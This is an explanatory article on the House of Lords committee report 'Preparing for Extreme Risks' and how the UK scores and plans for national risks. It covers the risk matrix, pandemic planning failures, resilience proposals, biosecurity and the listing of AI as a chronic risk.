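# The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee and its report "Preparing for Extreme Risks"

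## The committee, its inquiry and the system it examined

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) is a parliamentary report on how the United Kingdom identifies, ranks and prepares for national disasters. It deals mainly with the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country and its interests overseas, and the National Risk Register (NRR). The NRR, first issued in 2008, is the public version of the NSRA. The committee found the system behind them deficient, too secretive and biased against unlikely but severe risks, and it proposed an independent office to check how well the government was preparing.

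The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, has permanent select committees and also sets up temporary ones, each of which examines a single subject and then dissolves. Both kinds can gather written submissions, question witnesses in public and make recommendations, which ministers are free to reject. The government has undertaken to answer Lords reports in writing, normally within two months, but by then a temporary committee has dissolved and cannot press ministers further. The government took about three and a half months to answer "Preparing for Extreme Risks".

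The Lords appointed the committee on 15 October 2020, in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, to consider "risk assessment and risk planning in the context of disruptive national hazards". They reappointed it on 13 May 2021, when a new session of Parliament began. It published its only report on 3 December 2021 and, according to the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee* page, ceased to exist on publication. The pandemic was the obvious reason for the inquiry. In a later speech (Parallel Parliament, 2023), Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, the Conservative peer who chaired it, recalled that officials had said other governments regarded the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) as a gold standard, and that they had expected a coronavirus pandemic to kill up to 100 people, when about 211,000 had died by the time he spoke.

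### Members and evidence

Arbuthnot's eleven colleagues on the committee were Lords Browne of Ladyton, Clement-Jones, Mair, O'Shaughnessy, Rees of Ludlow, Robertson of Port Ellen, Triesman and Willetts, Baronesses McGregor-Smith and Symons of Vernham Dean, and Viscount Thurso. Browne and Robertson were former defence secretaries. Mair, an engineer, was the founding head of the Cambridge infrastructure research centre CSIC.

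Lord Rees, an astronomer, had the most influence on the choice of subject. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose researchers study dangers that could destroy or permanently cripple civilisation. In the Lords debate of January 2023, the minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe credited him with having "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" the report (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). Browne and Triesman were visiting researchers at the same centre, which also submitted written evidence and supplied a witness, Simon Beard. The members declared these ties, which meant that a quarter of the committee already had links with people who think governments neglect unlikely catastrophes. The committee reached the same conclusion.

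Lord Clement-Jones had a background in artificial intelligence. He had chaired a Lords select committee on the subject in 2017–18, although he declared no AI-related interests for this inquiry.

The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions, almost all of them remote, between 25 November 2020 and 23 June 2021. It began with the officials who ran the system and with former government chief scientific advisers. It then took evidence on particular risks (AI, biosecurity, infrastructure, and the nuclear, oil and gas industries) and later heard from insurers, the armed forces, charities, local planners and the devolved governments. In one session it heard from three novelists, Robert Harris, Adrian Tchaikovsky and Peter F. Hamilton.

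In June 2021, as the hearings were ending, the government let members read the NSRA at its lower classification, Official-Sensitive. They used it to test their conclusions but could not discuss its contents in print. Readers therefore cannot check some of the committee's conclusions about the document.

### One risk's path through the system in 2021

In a severe solar storm, the sun throws out radiation and charged particles that can induce currents in power lines, damage grid transformers and disable satellite navigation. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy published the government's strategy for such storms in September 2021. The 2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) contained about 130 risks, including solar storms, and each went through broadly the same process, which the committee pieced together from testimony and private correspondence with the Cabinet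 Office.

Department officials began by looking for dangers in their own policy area. For each danger they wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario to plan for, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. They consulted scientists, industry and the intelligence agencies, but had no formula for deciding how severe the scenario should be. For a solar storm, they might choose a repeat of the Carrington Event of 1859, the largest since modern records began, or something milder. The choice mattered because the later scores and plans were all based on that one scenario.

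The scenario then went to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat (CCS), the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the NSRA. The CCS arranged for expert groups to challenge it and sent it back to the department. Officials there filled in a template, giving the event a score from one to five for its likelihood in the next two years and another for its impact, and noting how uncertain they were. The department's chief scientific adviser reviewed the result.

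The last stage was sign-off, in which the CCS gathered the templates and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser reviewed the whole set along with committees of officials and ministers. It is unclear how closely ministers looked at the entries before that stage. Roger Hargreaves, the director of the CCS, was only "pretty sure" that secretaries of state approved their own departments' entries. A subcommittee of the National Security Council had signed off the 2019 edition, but the government disbanded it in July of that year. The committee wanted it reinstated, and ministers had set up a successor by March 2022, when the government replied in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022).

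Each risk in the finished assessment had a lead government department, whose secretary of state was accountable for plans to prevent or cope with it. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat (CCS) could press departments but had no power to audit them. Every two years the government published the National Risk Register (NRR), which outlined the main risks, described what officials were doing about them, and advised households and firms. The edition current during the inquiry was published in December 2020.

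England's 38 Local Resilience Forums carried out the last step. These are partnerships in which the emergency services, councils, the NHS and other bodies plan for emergencies in one area. The forums are not legal entities, but their members have duties under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which obliges the main responders to assess risks, draw up plans and warn the public. Each forum received the Official-Sensitive NSRA and had to work out what an event such as a long power failure would mean for its own hospitals and care homes. Forum staff complained that they had to copy the national information into local templates by hand before they could start.

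### Acute, chronic and extreme risks

An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that gradually erodes the economy, communities or national security. A standard example is antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs stop working against infections.

The committee defined extreme risks as high-impact events that would cause "widespread damage to many aspects of our society" and compromise the government's strategic objectives. The definition doesn't mention probability, so an extreme risk can be quite likely. It also covers disasters far less severe than the end of civilisation, including some regional ones. It describes extreme risks as events, although the committee had just said that they include slow ones such as the collapse of an ice sheet. This matters in practice because planners who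 wait for a distinct event before acting may never see one.

### The case for general resilience

Under the existing system, officials forecast particular disasters and departments planned for each one. The committee's central proposal was to make the system's main purpose resilience, meaning the ability to withstand, adapt to and recover from shocks, including those nobody foresaw.

Firms and public services have cut spare capacity to save money and rely on just-in-time deliveries. Their networks also depend on each other: telecoms need electricity, and the electricity grid increasingly needs telecoms. A failure can therefore spread in ways that planners did not foresee, and no list of scenarios will cover them all. If so, money is better spent on measures that help in any emergency, such as spare capacity, trained people and flexible plans. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister,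 told the committee that Britain was weakest at responding to events it had not predicted. The Covid-19 pandemic fits his description. The government had placed pandemic influenza in its top tier of risks since 2010 but was still unprepared for a coronavirus.

Tim Watson, a professor of cyber security at Warwick, went further and argued that optimising for listed dangers often damages general resilience, though he also called listing them "a really good thing to do". The committee did not propose to abolish the list, and its recommendations were milder than the rhetoric about moving away from discrete risks. It recommended organising the NSRA around consequences common to many disasters, such as loss of power and mass casualties, and keeping a shorter list of the gravest risks and those that need specialised planning. It also asked for a dedicated pandemic plan and a renewed Biological Security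 Strategy, both of which prepare for particular risks.

The Cabinet Office replied that officials already worked this way. They looked across the impacts of every risk in the NSRA and derived planning assumptions, which served as a benchmark for generic capabilities. This narrows the disagreement a good deal but does not remove it, because the assumptions come from the NSRA's list of risks. If an unlisted disaster would do more damage than any listed one, capabilities sized to the list will be too small.

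General resilience also has limits against extreme risks. Spare hospital beds help in almost any emergency, but they are no substitute for a vaccine against a new virus. Space weather, the committee's favourite example, shows the need for both general resilience and specific preparation. Britain would have about 12 hours' notice of a severe solar storm, but forecasters would learn how badly it would strike only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived. Nobody can organise much in that time, so the ability to manage without power or satellite navigation is very important. But strengthening the grid against solar storms is specific work, which engineers do because someone identified those storms as a risk.

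Several witnesses blamed the Treasury, whose appraisal rules discount future benefits, for making it hard to spend now on preparing for something that may never happen. The committee cited research that put the benefits of reducing disaster risk at about four times the cost on average, with some climate adaptations returning ten times their cost or more. Climate adaptation prepares for a known risk, so these figures are better evidence for spending early than for spending on general resilience. The committee asked for a spending target. The Cabinet Office agreed with the principle of investing in resilience but did not set a target.

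### The "whole of society" proposals

Central government cannot provide this sort of resilience alone, and the committee wanted it to stop trying to do so alone. The committee's models were Sweden and Singapore, which both practise "total defence", in which households, firms and voluntary groups have roles in an emergency alongside the state.

The committee wanted Local Resilience Forums to have a basis in law, ring-fenced funding and a national meeting at least twice a year, timed so that they could contribute to the NSRA before officials finished it. The forums had taken on more work since 2004 while council funding fell. By 2018–19, local authority spending on emergency planning was 35% lower in real terms than in 2009–10. The committee also proposed a legal duty on operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited continuity plans. It wanted ministers to explore ways of sharing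 catastrophic losses with insurers, similar to Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurer backed by a government guarantee.

The government was considering a civilian reserve, which ministers described as about 1,000 people, mostly retired planners. The committee thought this unambitious. It preferred to map charities' existing volunteers, coordinate them nationally and pay them for working days lost in an emergency. It also wanted the public to receive a preparedness brochure every two years, modelled on Sweden's *If Crisis or War Comes*.

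Much of the supporting testimony came from people with a stake in the outcome. Forum officers wanted more money for their forums, and charities wanted a reserve that would rely on them. The witness who judged the Swedish brochure a success worked for the agency that issued it. He said that people had received it well and remembered its contents, but this does not show that they would fare better in a crisis.

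The Cabinet Office refused only two of the report's recommendations, both in this group. It would not impose the duty to publish continuity plans, because departments already worked with operators and publication could create a security risk. It also would not pay volunteers. It accepted the case for funding the forums and pointed to £7.5 million a year for three years, a little under £200,000 a year for each forum if shared equally. It agreed in principle on the forums' legal status but left the matter to a review of the 2004 Act. It promised a business group within the UK Resilience Forum, a new consultative body, and went ahead with plans to pilot its own reserve of current and former civil servants. It agreed that the public should know more about risk but did not commit to a brochure.

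Some of this was still in progress in 2026. In April a minister told the Lords that the government had set aside £2.5 million to test stronger leadership and accountability in the forums (Westminster Brief). Each English forum is also to have a dedicated government adviser, according to evidence given to UK Parliament. In a progress report on its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2026) announced that a national public preparedness campaign, built around the GOV.UK/Prepare website, would start later in the year, nearly five years after the committee asked for its brochure.

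## How the government scored risks, and what the committee found wrong

The 2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) scored each risk from one to five for its likelihood over two years and from one to five for its impact. Each step up either scale meant a tenfold increase, so a risk that scored four for likelihood was about a hundred times as likely as one that scored two. Officials plotted the two scores on a matrix, which let them compare floods with terrorist attacks.

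Officials scored likelihood using historical records and numerical models where they had them, and judgement where they did not. They scored impact by considering harm in seven areas: human welfare, the economy, essential services, the environment, public behaviour, security and international relations. Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that the overall impact score was an average of the separate scores, and that this average was not meaningful.

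### The two-year horizon

Roger Hargreaves, whose secretariat compiled the NSRA, defended the two-year period by arguing that longer forecasts are less certain. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed, telling the committee that "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one such disaster in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 2% over two years, 5% over five and 18% over twenty. A minister deciding whether to strengthen a power station that will run for decades needs the twenty-year figure, but the 2019 method produced the two-year figure.

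The short period also makes rare disasters look less important beside common ones. A hazard with a 20% chance each year has a 36% chance of happening at least once over two years and 99% over twenty. It is about 18 times as likely as the rare disaster over two years, but only about five times as likely over twenty.

The committee recommended a standard horizon of five years. This alone would leave many scores unchanged, because the likelihood of a hazard with a 1% annual chance would rise only from 2% to 5%, less than half a point on a scale with tenfold steps. The better arguments for a longer horizon are that officials chose risks for the NSRA by their two-year likelihood, so rare ones could miss the list, and that some risks are growing. The committee also wanted a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, unlikely risks, risks with unpredictable timing and the most serious risks. This was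 the more important half of the proposal, because the same hazard reaches 14% over 15 years, nearly a full point higher than over two.

A related complaint concerned a risk's "velocity". Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, used the word for how fast a risk's likelihood changes, not how fast a disaster unfolds once it has begun. An assessment revised every two years can miss a technology that goes from harmless to dangerous within a year. The Institute of Risk Management, a professional body, wanted the assessment to be a "live" document. Gideon Henderson, the environment department's chief scientific adviser, agreed that officials should inspect risks continually, but he wanted to keep a regular deadline because deadlines make people act. The committee asked for every risk to be reassessed yearly, and more often where the danger was changing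 quickly.

### Why unlikely disasters can score too low

The committee pointed out that likelihood estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which is at least one point on the five-point scale. The problem is worst for malicious acts, because there are few statistics on them. Vallance warned that officials calculated the likelihood of attacks and accidents in different ways, which could skew planning and funding. He advised decision-makers not to base their priorities on the matrix alone. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, thought people focused too much on likelihood and forgot that some improbable events would do too much damage to ignore.

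The impact scale also stops at five, a problem the committee did not work through. Suppose that five means 10,000 deaths or more (an invented threshold, again for illustration). A disaster that kills 20,000 people and one that kills two million both score five, though the second would score seven if the scale continued. If the smaller disaster is ten times as likely, it will sit higher on the matrix, even though the larger one accounts for ten times as many expected deaths.

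The bottom of the likelihood scale has the opposite effect. The lowest possible score is one, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance looks likelier than it is if officials list it at all. The method therefore does not necessarily understate every extreme risk. It most clearly understates risks that officials leave out as too improbable, and those whose damage goes far beyond the top of the impact scale.

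Averaging the scores makes things worse because it can hide a severe harm. An event that scored five for human welfare and two for each of the other six kinds of harm would average 2.4, about the same as an event that was a moderate nuisance in every area. Beddington wanted the government to show the effects separately, which would at least let readers see the five.

The committee concluded that the matrix "may be misleading and lead to a false sense of confidence". It recommended adding a second matrix that plotted impact against vulnerability, meaning how badly placed the country is to cope. Engineers can inspect a power grid for weak points without knowing the probability of a terrorist attack, which nobody can observe directly. But a country is vulnerable to almost anything sufficiently bad, so a minister could not use vulnerability alone to decide whether to spend money on asteroids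 or on floods. The committee was therefore right to want to keep the old matrix as well.

### One scenario, and the "100 fatalities"

Both scores depended on a single scenario, so choosing a milder one lowered the impact score and tended to raise the likelihood score. Beddington spoke of "enormous variation" between the worst case, the reasonable worst case and the most probable one. He, Vallance and Sir Mark Walport, another former chief scientific adviser, suggested using more than one scenario for a risk. The committee recommended this wherever a risk could take several forms.

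In the 2017 National Risk Register (NRR), officials gave pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five. For influenza, they described an outbreak in which up to half the population had symptoms and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. For emerging infectious diseases, which included new coronaviruses, they expected several thousand people to have symptoms and up to 100 to die. Lord Arbuthnot was a little unfair to treat the second estimate as a forecast for a coronavirus pandemic, because it described an outbreak that stayed small. But the entry included no scenario for a larger outbreak.

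The likelihood score was reasonable, since officials thought a new disease quite likely and one arrived within three years. The two-year horizon was not the problem either, because the 2017 register covered the next five years. Even the impact score was right in a narrow sense, because an outbreak that kills 100 people should score far below one that kills hundreds of thousands.

The main fault was the scenario, which underestimated deaths by a factor of more than 2,000 compared with the 211,000 that Arbuthnot cited in 2023. That is an error of more than three points on a scale where each point is a tenfold increase. Better arithmetic would not have corrected this. Using several scenarios might have, but only if someone had written a severe one and colleagues had taken it seriously. Experts who share an assumption can easily write three scenarios that all contain it. Hargreaves said there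 had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic meant influenza, and Millett recalled that senior policymakers reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions.

Better scenarios would have helped, but planning also failed because the government did not fully act on the warnings it had. The influenza entry already gave it a reason to prepare for up to 750,000 deaths, many more than Covid had caused when Arbuthnot spoke. In 2016 officials simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient" for a severe one. Karen Reddin, a disaster management lecturer who took part, blamed a "lack of will" to act on the lessons while the EU referendum and Brexit competed for attention. The same year, Exercise Alice simulated a large outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and raised questions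 about quarantine and protective equipment that arose again in 2020.

### Risks in isolation

The NSRA mostly treated risks one at a time, which can miss how one failure causes others. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, told the committee that in his team's tests of the electricity system, 40% of the failures they examined led to failures in other infrastructure that needed power. In separate work on flooding, his team found that 15% of homes were at risk of flooding, while 60% depended on infrastructure that was at risk. A planner who counts only flooded homes will therefore leave out many households that could lose water or electricity because of a flood elsewhere.

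The committee therefore wanted the NSRA to include scenarios in which one failure sets off others, with computer models of infrastructure to show where this might happen. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician, and his colleague Alexandra Freeman supported the committee's plan to organise the document around common consequences. They suggested starting from the impacts and working backwards, because the knock-on effects of different disasters are often alike. However, Ian Lisk, who gave evidence on natural hazards, said no country had found a neat way of assessing linked risks.

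### Missing risks, slow risks and the length of the list

In 2010 an Icelandic volcano, Eyjafjallajökull, erupted for 39 days. Its ash closed about 300 European airports and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Neither the 2008 nor the 2010 register mentioned volcanoes, because the government had overlooked the risk rather than scored it wrongly. Beddington, then chief scientific adviser, said that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland", although eruptions there are common.

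The committee also complained that the NSRA was too long and grew with every edition. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, thought that the 38 risks in the 2020 public register gave little help in setting priorities. But the surest way to avoid another omission like the volcano is to keep adding entries. The committee's answer was to plan for consequences that different risks share. This would help with an unlisted volcano if planners had already prepared for a long closure of airspace for some other reason, but not with a danger whose effects were also new.

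Chronic risks fit the method badly for a different reason. Antimicrobial resistance, for example, is already happening and slowly getting worse, so it makes little sense to estimate its likelihood over the next two years. The committee proposed using the 15-year assessment for such risks, but it did not say how officials should score a trend on a scale designed for events.

It also recommended sorting risks by how they need to be managed, using a scheme from Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher who thought that likelihood and impact left out too much. His nine indicators cover damage, probability and uncertainty, as well as how widespread, persistent and reversible the harm is, how long it takes to appear, how unfairly it falls and how much social disorder it could cause. From these he derived six classes of risk, with names from Greek mythology.

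| Class | Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | High impact, low probability | Nuclear energy, large chemical plants |
| Cyclops | High impact, very uncertain likelihood | Floods, earthquakes |
| Pythia | Both impact and likelihood highly uncertain | Human interventions in ecosystems |
| Pandora's box | Both uncertain, with lasting, widespread and irreversible damage | Organic pollutants |
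| Cassandra | Both high and fairly well known, but the damage comes late | Climate change |
| Medusa | Both low, but the public is much more worried than experts are | Electromagnetic fields from mobile phones |

Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of the scheme. It helpfully separates problems that a matrix can put in the same square. More research into likelihood may be worth the money for a Cyclops risk, whereas experts already know enough about a Cassandra risk and the difficulty is getting anyone to act. But the boundaries are less clear than the names suggest. A new pandemic could be a Cyclops or a Pythia, depending on how well one thinks its effects are understood, and the committee did not show where the NSRA's risks would go. It accepted that the labels might need changing.

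### The government's reply and the engineers' review

In January 2021, ten months before the committee reported, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked engineers to review the same 2019 method. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* sets out the lessons from interviews and 17 case studies. It advises organisations to give less weight to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness, to consider a range of scenarios, and to review each risk as often as it requires. The committee wanted similar changes, so it is hard to tell whether the committee or the Academy persuaded the government.

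In one of the case studies, the electricity system operator for Great Britain uses four scenarios for energy supply and demand up to 2050, which differ in how fast the country decarbonises and how much society changes. The operator can then look for investments it would not much regret under any of them. With the NSRA's single scenario, planners had a target to prepare for but could not tell whether the same plan would work if events went differently.

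In its March 2022 reply, the Cabinet Office defended using the same method for malicious and non-malicious risks, but accepted much of the criticism. Officials would use several scenarios for a risk where this reduced uncertainty or where the scenarios would need different responses. They would look up to five years ahead where they could, but keep to two years for malicious risks, because they thought the uncertainty beyond that was unacceptable. They would also update risks continuously, as needed, and assess chronic risks separately.

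Officials made weaker commitments on other points. They would "consider" a greater focus on vulnerability and explain more clearly how they already took it into account. They would give "due consideration" to Renn's classes once the next NSRA was finished. They promised exercises on cascading risks after completing the assessment, but the committee had wanted the assessment itself to include such scenarios. They did not commit to the 15-year assessments.

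The Academy says officials adopted many of its recommendations in the 2021–22 cycle. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) also traces changes in the 2023 assessment and register to the review, which a Sheffield engineer led. In January 2023 a minister told the Lords that outside challenge had made the new NSRA "more robust", as Parallel Parliament records. The Academy and the government were both judging work they had taken part in.

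### Which objections still stand

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* now uses a time horizon of five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones. The government moved to continuous updating in 2025, the year it published the *National Risk Register 2025*. The *National Risk Register 2023* has a section on chronic risks, and the government has since published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. These changes address the committee's complaints about infrequent updates and about assessing slow problems with a method designed for sudden ones, but only partly address its complaint about the time horizon.

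They have also made malicious and non-malicious risks harder to compare, because the two share a likelihood axis but are assessed over different periods. If an attack and an accident each have a 1% chance per year, the matrix shows about 2% for the attack and 5% for the accident, so anyone who compares their positions will think the accident more than twice as likely. Vallance's worry about comparing the two kinds of risk applies, if anything, more strongly than it did in 2021. Robert Hall, in *UK risk register digest*, also objected that the government had extended the period only for non-malicious risks, and he doubted that past frequencies were a good guide to the future.

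The impact scale still ends at five, and the public matrix still shows one worst-case scenario for each risk. Officials may use other scenarios, but the matrix does not show them. The objection about extremely severe events therefore still applies, at least to the public register.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen among the most significant risks, so the pandemic scenario no longer assumes influenza. The BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) that the register published in July 2026 gives a pandemic a high likelihood and a potentially catastrophic impact. This corrects the 2017 mistake about new diseases, but it does less to prevent a similar mistake about another risk, because officials still have to imagine the severe version before they can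 score it.

Cascading failures remain the least settled issue. In its 2026 progress report, the UK government called the country's risks "increasingly volatile, diverse and interconnected". *Are we ready?* (House of Lords, 2026), published that November by another Lords committee, on national resilience, concluded that most resilience plans were out of date because they dealt with single emergencies rather than several that happened together or set each other off. This conclusion is about plans rather than the NSRA's scores, but it is very close to the objection that Arbuthnot's committee made five years earlier. The newer committee wants regular stress tests across sectors (UK Parliament, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026). Such tests could show planners which services would fail together, which they cannot learn from a matrix that plots each risk separately.

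## AI and other emerging technology as national risks

Officials can score the risk of a flood from past floods, but a new technology has little history, and its dangers can change between editions of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The committee chose AI as one of its case studies for oral evidence, but very little of that evidence appears in the published report. The main text mentions AI twice, in the list of case studies and in a sentence about international cooperation, and none of the recommendations mention AI.

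### The AI evidence and what became of it

Four witnesses gave evidence on AI in one session. Simon Beard came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Stephen Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge. Caroline Gorski ran R2 Data Labs, Rolls-Royce's data business, and John Thornhill was innovation editor of the *Financial Times*.

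The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee reported that all four witnesses saw value in international efforts to tackle the risks posed by AI, but it did not explain what those risks were. The footnote to that sentence wrongly credits the remark to Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist who had appeared in a different session.

The committee used some of the panel's other remarks from the session on AI, but these were sensible advice about risk in general. Beard warned against "hype" about techniques for imagining the future, and thought such work should be open to challenge and involve a diverse group of people. Thornhill praised "total defence" and wanted top leaders to take part in emergency exercises.

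The committee had members who knew the subject, including Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Rees. Lord Willetts joined the board of Darktrace, a cyber security company that uses AI, during the inquiry. The committee preferred building general resilience to planning for particular disasters, which may partly explain why it wrote so little about AI. But it still gave separate boxes to climate change, solar storms, biological threats, Covid, the Icelandic volcano and a damaged reservoir in Derbyshire.

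Timing probably explains the omission better. The report came out a year before ChatGPT, and the committee could not point to a past AI disaster as it could to a pandemic or a volcanic eruption. This only partly excuses the omission, because the report covers solar storms even though nobody alive has seen one as large as the storm of 1859.

Some of the committee's general points apply to AI, although the committee did not make that connection itself. It wanted officials to reassess fast-changing risks more than once a year, and it warned that technological advances had increased the threat from people misusing tools that could also do good.

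The committee also found a gap in how the government used its own knowledge of new technology. In June 2021 the Prime Minister announced an Office for Science and Technology Strategy to advise on emerging technologies and scan for new developments. Sir Patrick Vallance, who was to lead it, told the committee that there were no plans for this work to inform the NSRA. He would see both, because he also reviewed the NSRA as Government Chief Scientific Adviser, but the link would depend on his memory and could be lost when he left. The committee asked officials to make more use of futures techniques in risk assessment, but it did not recommend connecting the new office to the NSRA.

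### Engineered pathogens and laboratory accidents

The report gave biological threats much more space. It distinguished "bioterror", the deliberate release of a disease or toxin, from "bio-error", a scientific mistake that endangers people. As an example of bioterror, the committee cited the anthrax sent through the US mail in 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. Its example of bio-error was a 1971 smallpox outbreak among fishermen on the Aral Sea, which it blamed on a leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory.

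Neither event came close to meeting the committee's definition of an extreme risk. The committee expected something worse because the technology had improved. Synthetic biology, in which scientists design and build biological material, had made it easier to recreate a known virus or to make existing bacteria more dangerous. Covid had also shown how much damage a new disease could do, although the committee said there was no evidence of malicious intent behind the pandemic.

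Much of the relevant research is "dual-use", meaning it has beneficial purposes but could also help someone cause harm. Cassidy Nelson, who co-led biosecurity research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told the committee that nobody oversaw this research. Vallance thought that multinational bodies had to lead on rogue actors and on "level 4" laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. He also wanted the World Health Organization to lead a worldwide disease surveillance scheme with long-term funding.

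The committee backed the surveillance scheme, asked for agreements to share data on new diseases, and said international agreements would be needed to reduce the danger from level 4 laboratories. Surveillance is useful for both natural and engineered diseases, but it detects outbreaks only after they have started. The committee proposed no specific controls on dual-use research, such as checks on who can order synthetic DNA. Its recommendations therefore addressed natural outbreaks better than the engineered ones it had described.

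The committee reported that the government had failed to carry out its 2018 Biological Security Strategy. The strategy was 48 pages long, with one page on implementation, and Opi Outhwaite, a legal academic, told the committee that officials had implemented "very little" of it by the start of the pandemic. A board of senior officials was supposed to oversee work across departments, but it was to report to a National Security Council subcommittee that the government disbanded a year after publishing the strategy. The committee wanted a debate in both Houses and a new strategy with an implementation plan, so that Parliament could follow its progress. The government published a new strategy in 2023.

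Biological risks already had the official recognition that some people now want for AI. The government had a strategy for them, and the National Risk Register (NRR) listed biological attack, but neither ensured that anyone did the necessary work.

### How AI entered the registers

The 2020 National Risk Register had no entry for AI. The government first included AI in the 2023 edition, in the section on chronic risks. The committee had not recommended an AI entry.

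In July 2025 the UK Government published a separate document on chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It lists 26 risks, from terrorism to skills shortages, under seven themes. The AI risk, titled "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", comes under technology and cyber security. The same theme includes changes in cyber threats, growing reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of a few global technology companies, and end-to-end encryption. The document contains only 25 assessments because the government was still reviewing end-to-end encryption and left that assessment out.

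The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed a new method for these risks because they thought estimates of probability and impact were less effective for long-running problems. They started with published research on the current state of each risk and asked experts inside and outside government to challenge their account of it. They then used workshops and existing government scenarios to consider how the risk might develop, and mapped the other risks it was most likely to affect. Officials therefore did not have to score a trend on a scale designed for events, a problem the committee had left unresolved.

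The weakness of the analysis, at least for AI, is that the government plans to revise it too rarely. The government calls the document a snapshot, and the minister Pat McFadden wrote in his foreword that each risk was evolving "every hour, every day". But he promised a new edition only before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. Waiting four years may be acceptable for the effects of an ageing population, but it is far too long for AI. The Alan Turing Institute researchers who told the committee about the "velocity" of risks were worried about this kind of delay.

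### What the "chronic" label changes

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, wants the government to add acute AI risks to the register. In February 2026, the government was asked in a written parliamentary question whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered without saying yes or no. He said officials kept the register under review so that it had the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparedness. He added that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios.

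Officials have already written such scenarios, and the disagreement is about whether emergency planners should have to prepare for one. Eight days later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, the science minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that the government was preparing for the possibility that AI would progress very rapidly and transform society and national security. He cited the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies serious risks from AI, including cyber misuse, help with chemical or biological weapons, and systems that act autonomously. This work could prevent an emergency or give warning of one, but Narayan did not mention a plan for responding if prevention failed.

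An acute risk has a reasonable worst-case scenario and a lead government department, and it counts towards the planning assumptions that officials use to judge whether the country has enough generators or hospital beds. Planners can rehearse the scenario, but listing a risk as acute doesn't guarantee that they will, so the committee recommended that every risk plan state how often officials would test it.

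Listing a risk as chronic places fewer demands on anyone. The UK Government gave examples of ways to reduce each risk, but warned that these might not represent current policy. It encouraged organisations to run their own workshops, in which staff combine several chronic risks into a story, follow its effects for up to 20 years and decide what to change. This is a reasonable way to plan for a slow trend, but the workshops do not establish whom a company should contact in an emergency.

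The label also affects who hears about the risk. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is meant for people who work on risk and resilience, including in businesses and voluntary organisations. A scenario in the science department's own register may never reach a hospital manager or a county emergency planner.

### The case for each side

One argument for keeping AI on the chronic list is that it does most of its damage through other risks. The government makes the same point about climate change, which makes severe weather more likely and more harmful. If criminals use AI to attack an electricity company, a hospital needs backup power just as it would after a storm. The committee wanted a shorter NSRA organised around common consequences, and a separate entry for each technology that might cause a power cut would make the document longer without helping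 the hospital prepare.

The likelihood of an AI loss-of-control disaster is also hard to score because officials have no past cases to count. On the risk matrix, their guess would look as reliable as the estimate for river flooding.

Uncertainty about a risk's likelihood is not a good enough reason to leave it off the register. Officials also have few statistics on terrorist attacks, but they put such attacks on the matrix because the country needs plans for them. Excluding risks because their likelihood is uncertain would leave out many of the unlikely and severe dangers that worried the committee most.

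The argument from common consequences is stronger, but the committee made an exception for the gravest risks and those that need specialised planning. The case for an acute AI entry therefore depends on whether responders would have to do anything that existing plans for cyber-attacks and power cuts do not cover.

The two labels are also compatible. The expansion of engineering biology is on the chronic list, while biological attack was already in the 2020 register as an event to plan for. Antimicrobial resistance is a chronic risk that makes outbreaks of infectious disease worse, and officials also plan for the outbreaks. They could likewise keep the chronic entry for AI, which describes the trend, and add a specific AI emergency. In the answer, Jarvis does not explain why the chronic listing should be enough.

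### Trying the distinction on two cases

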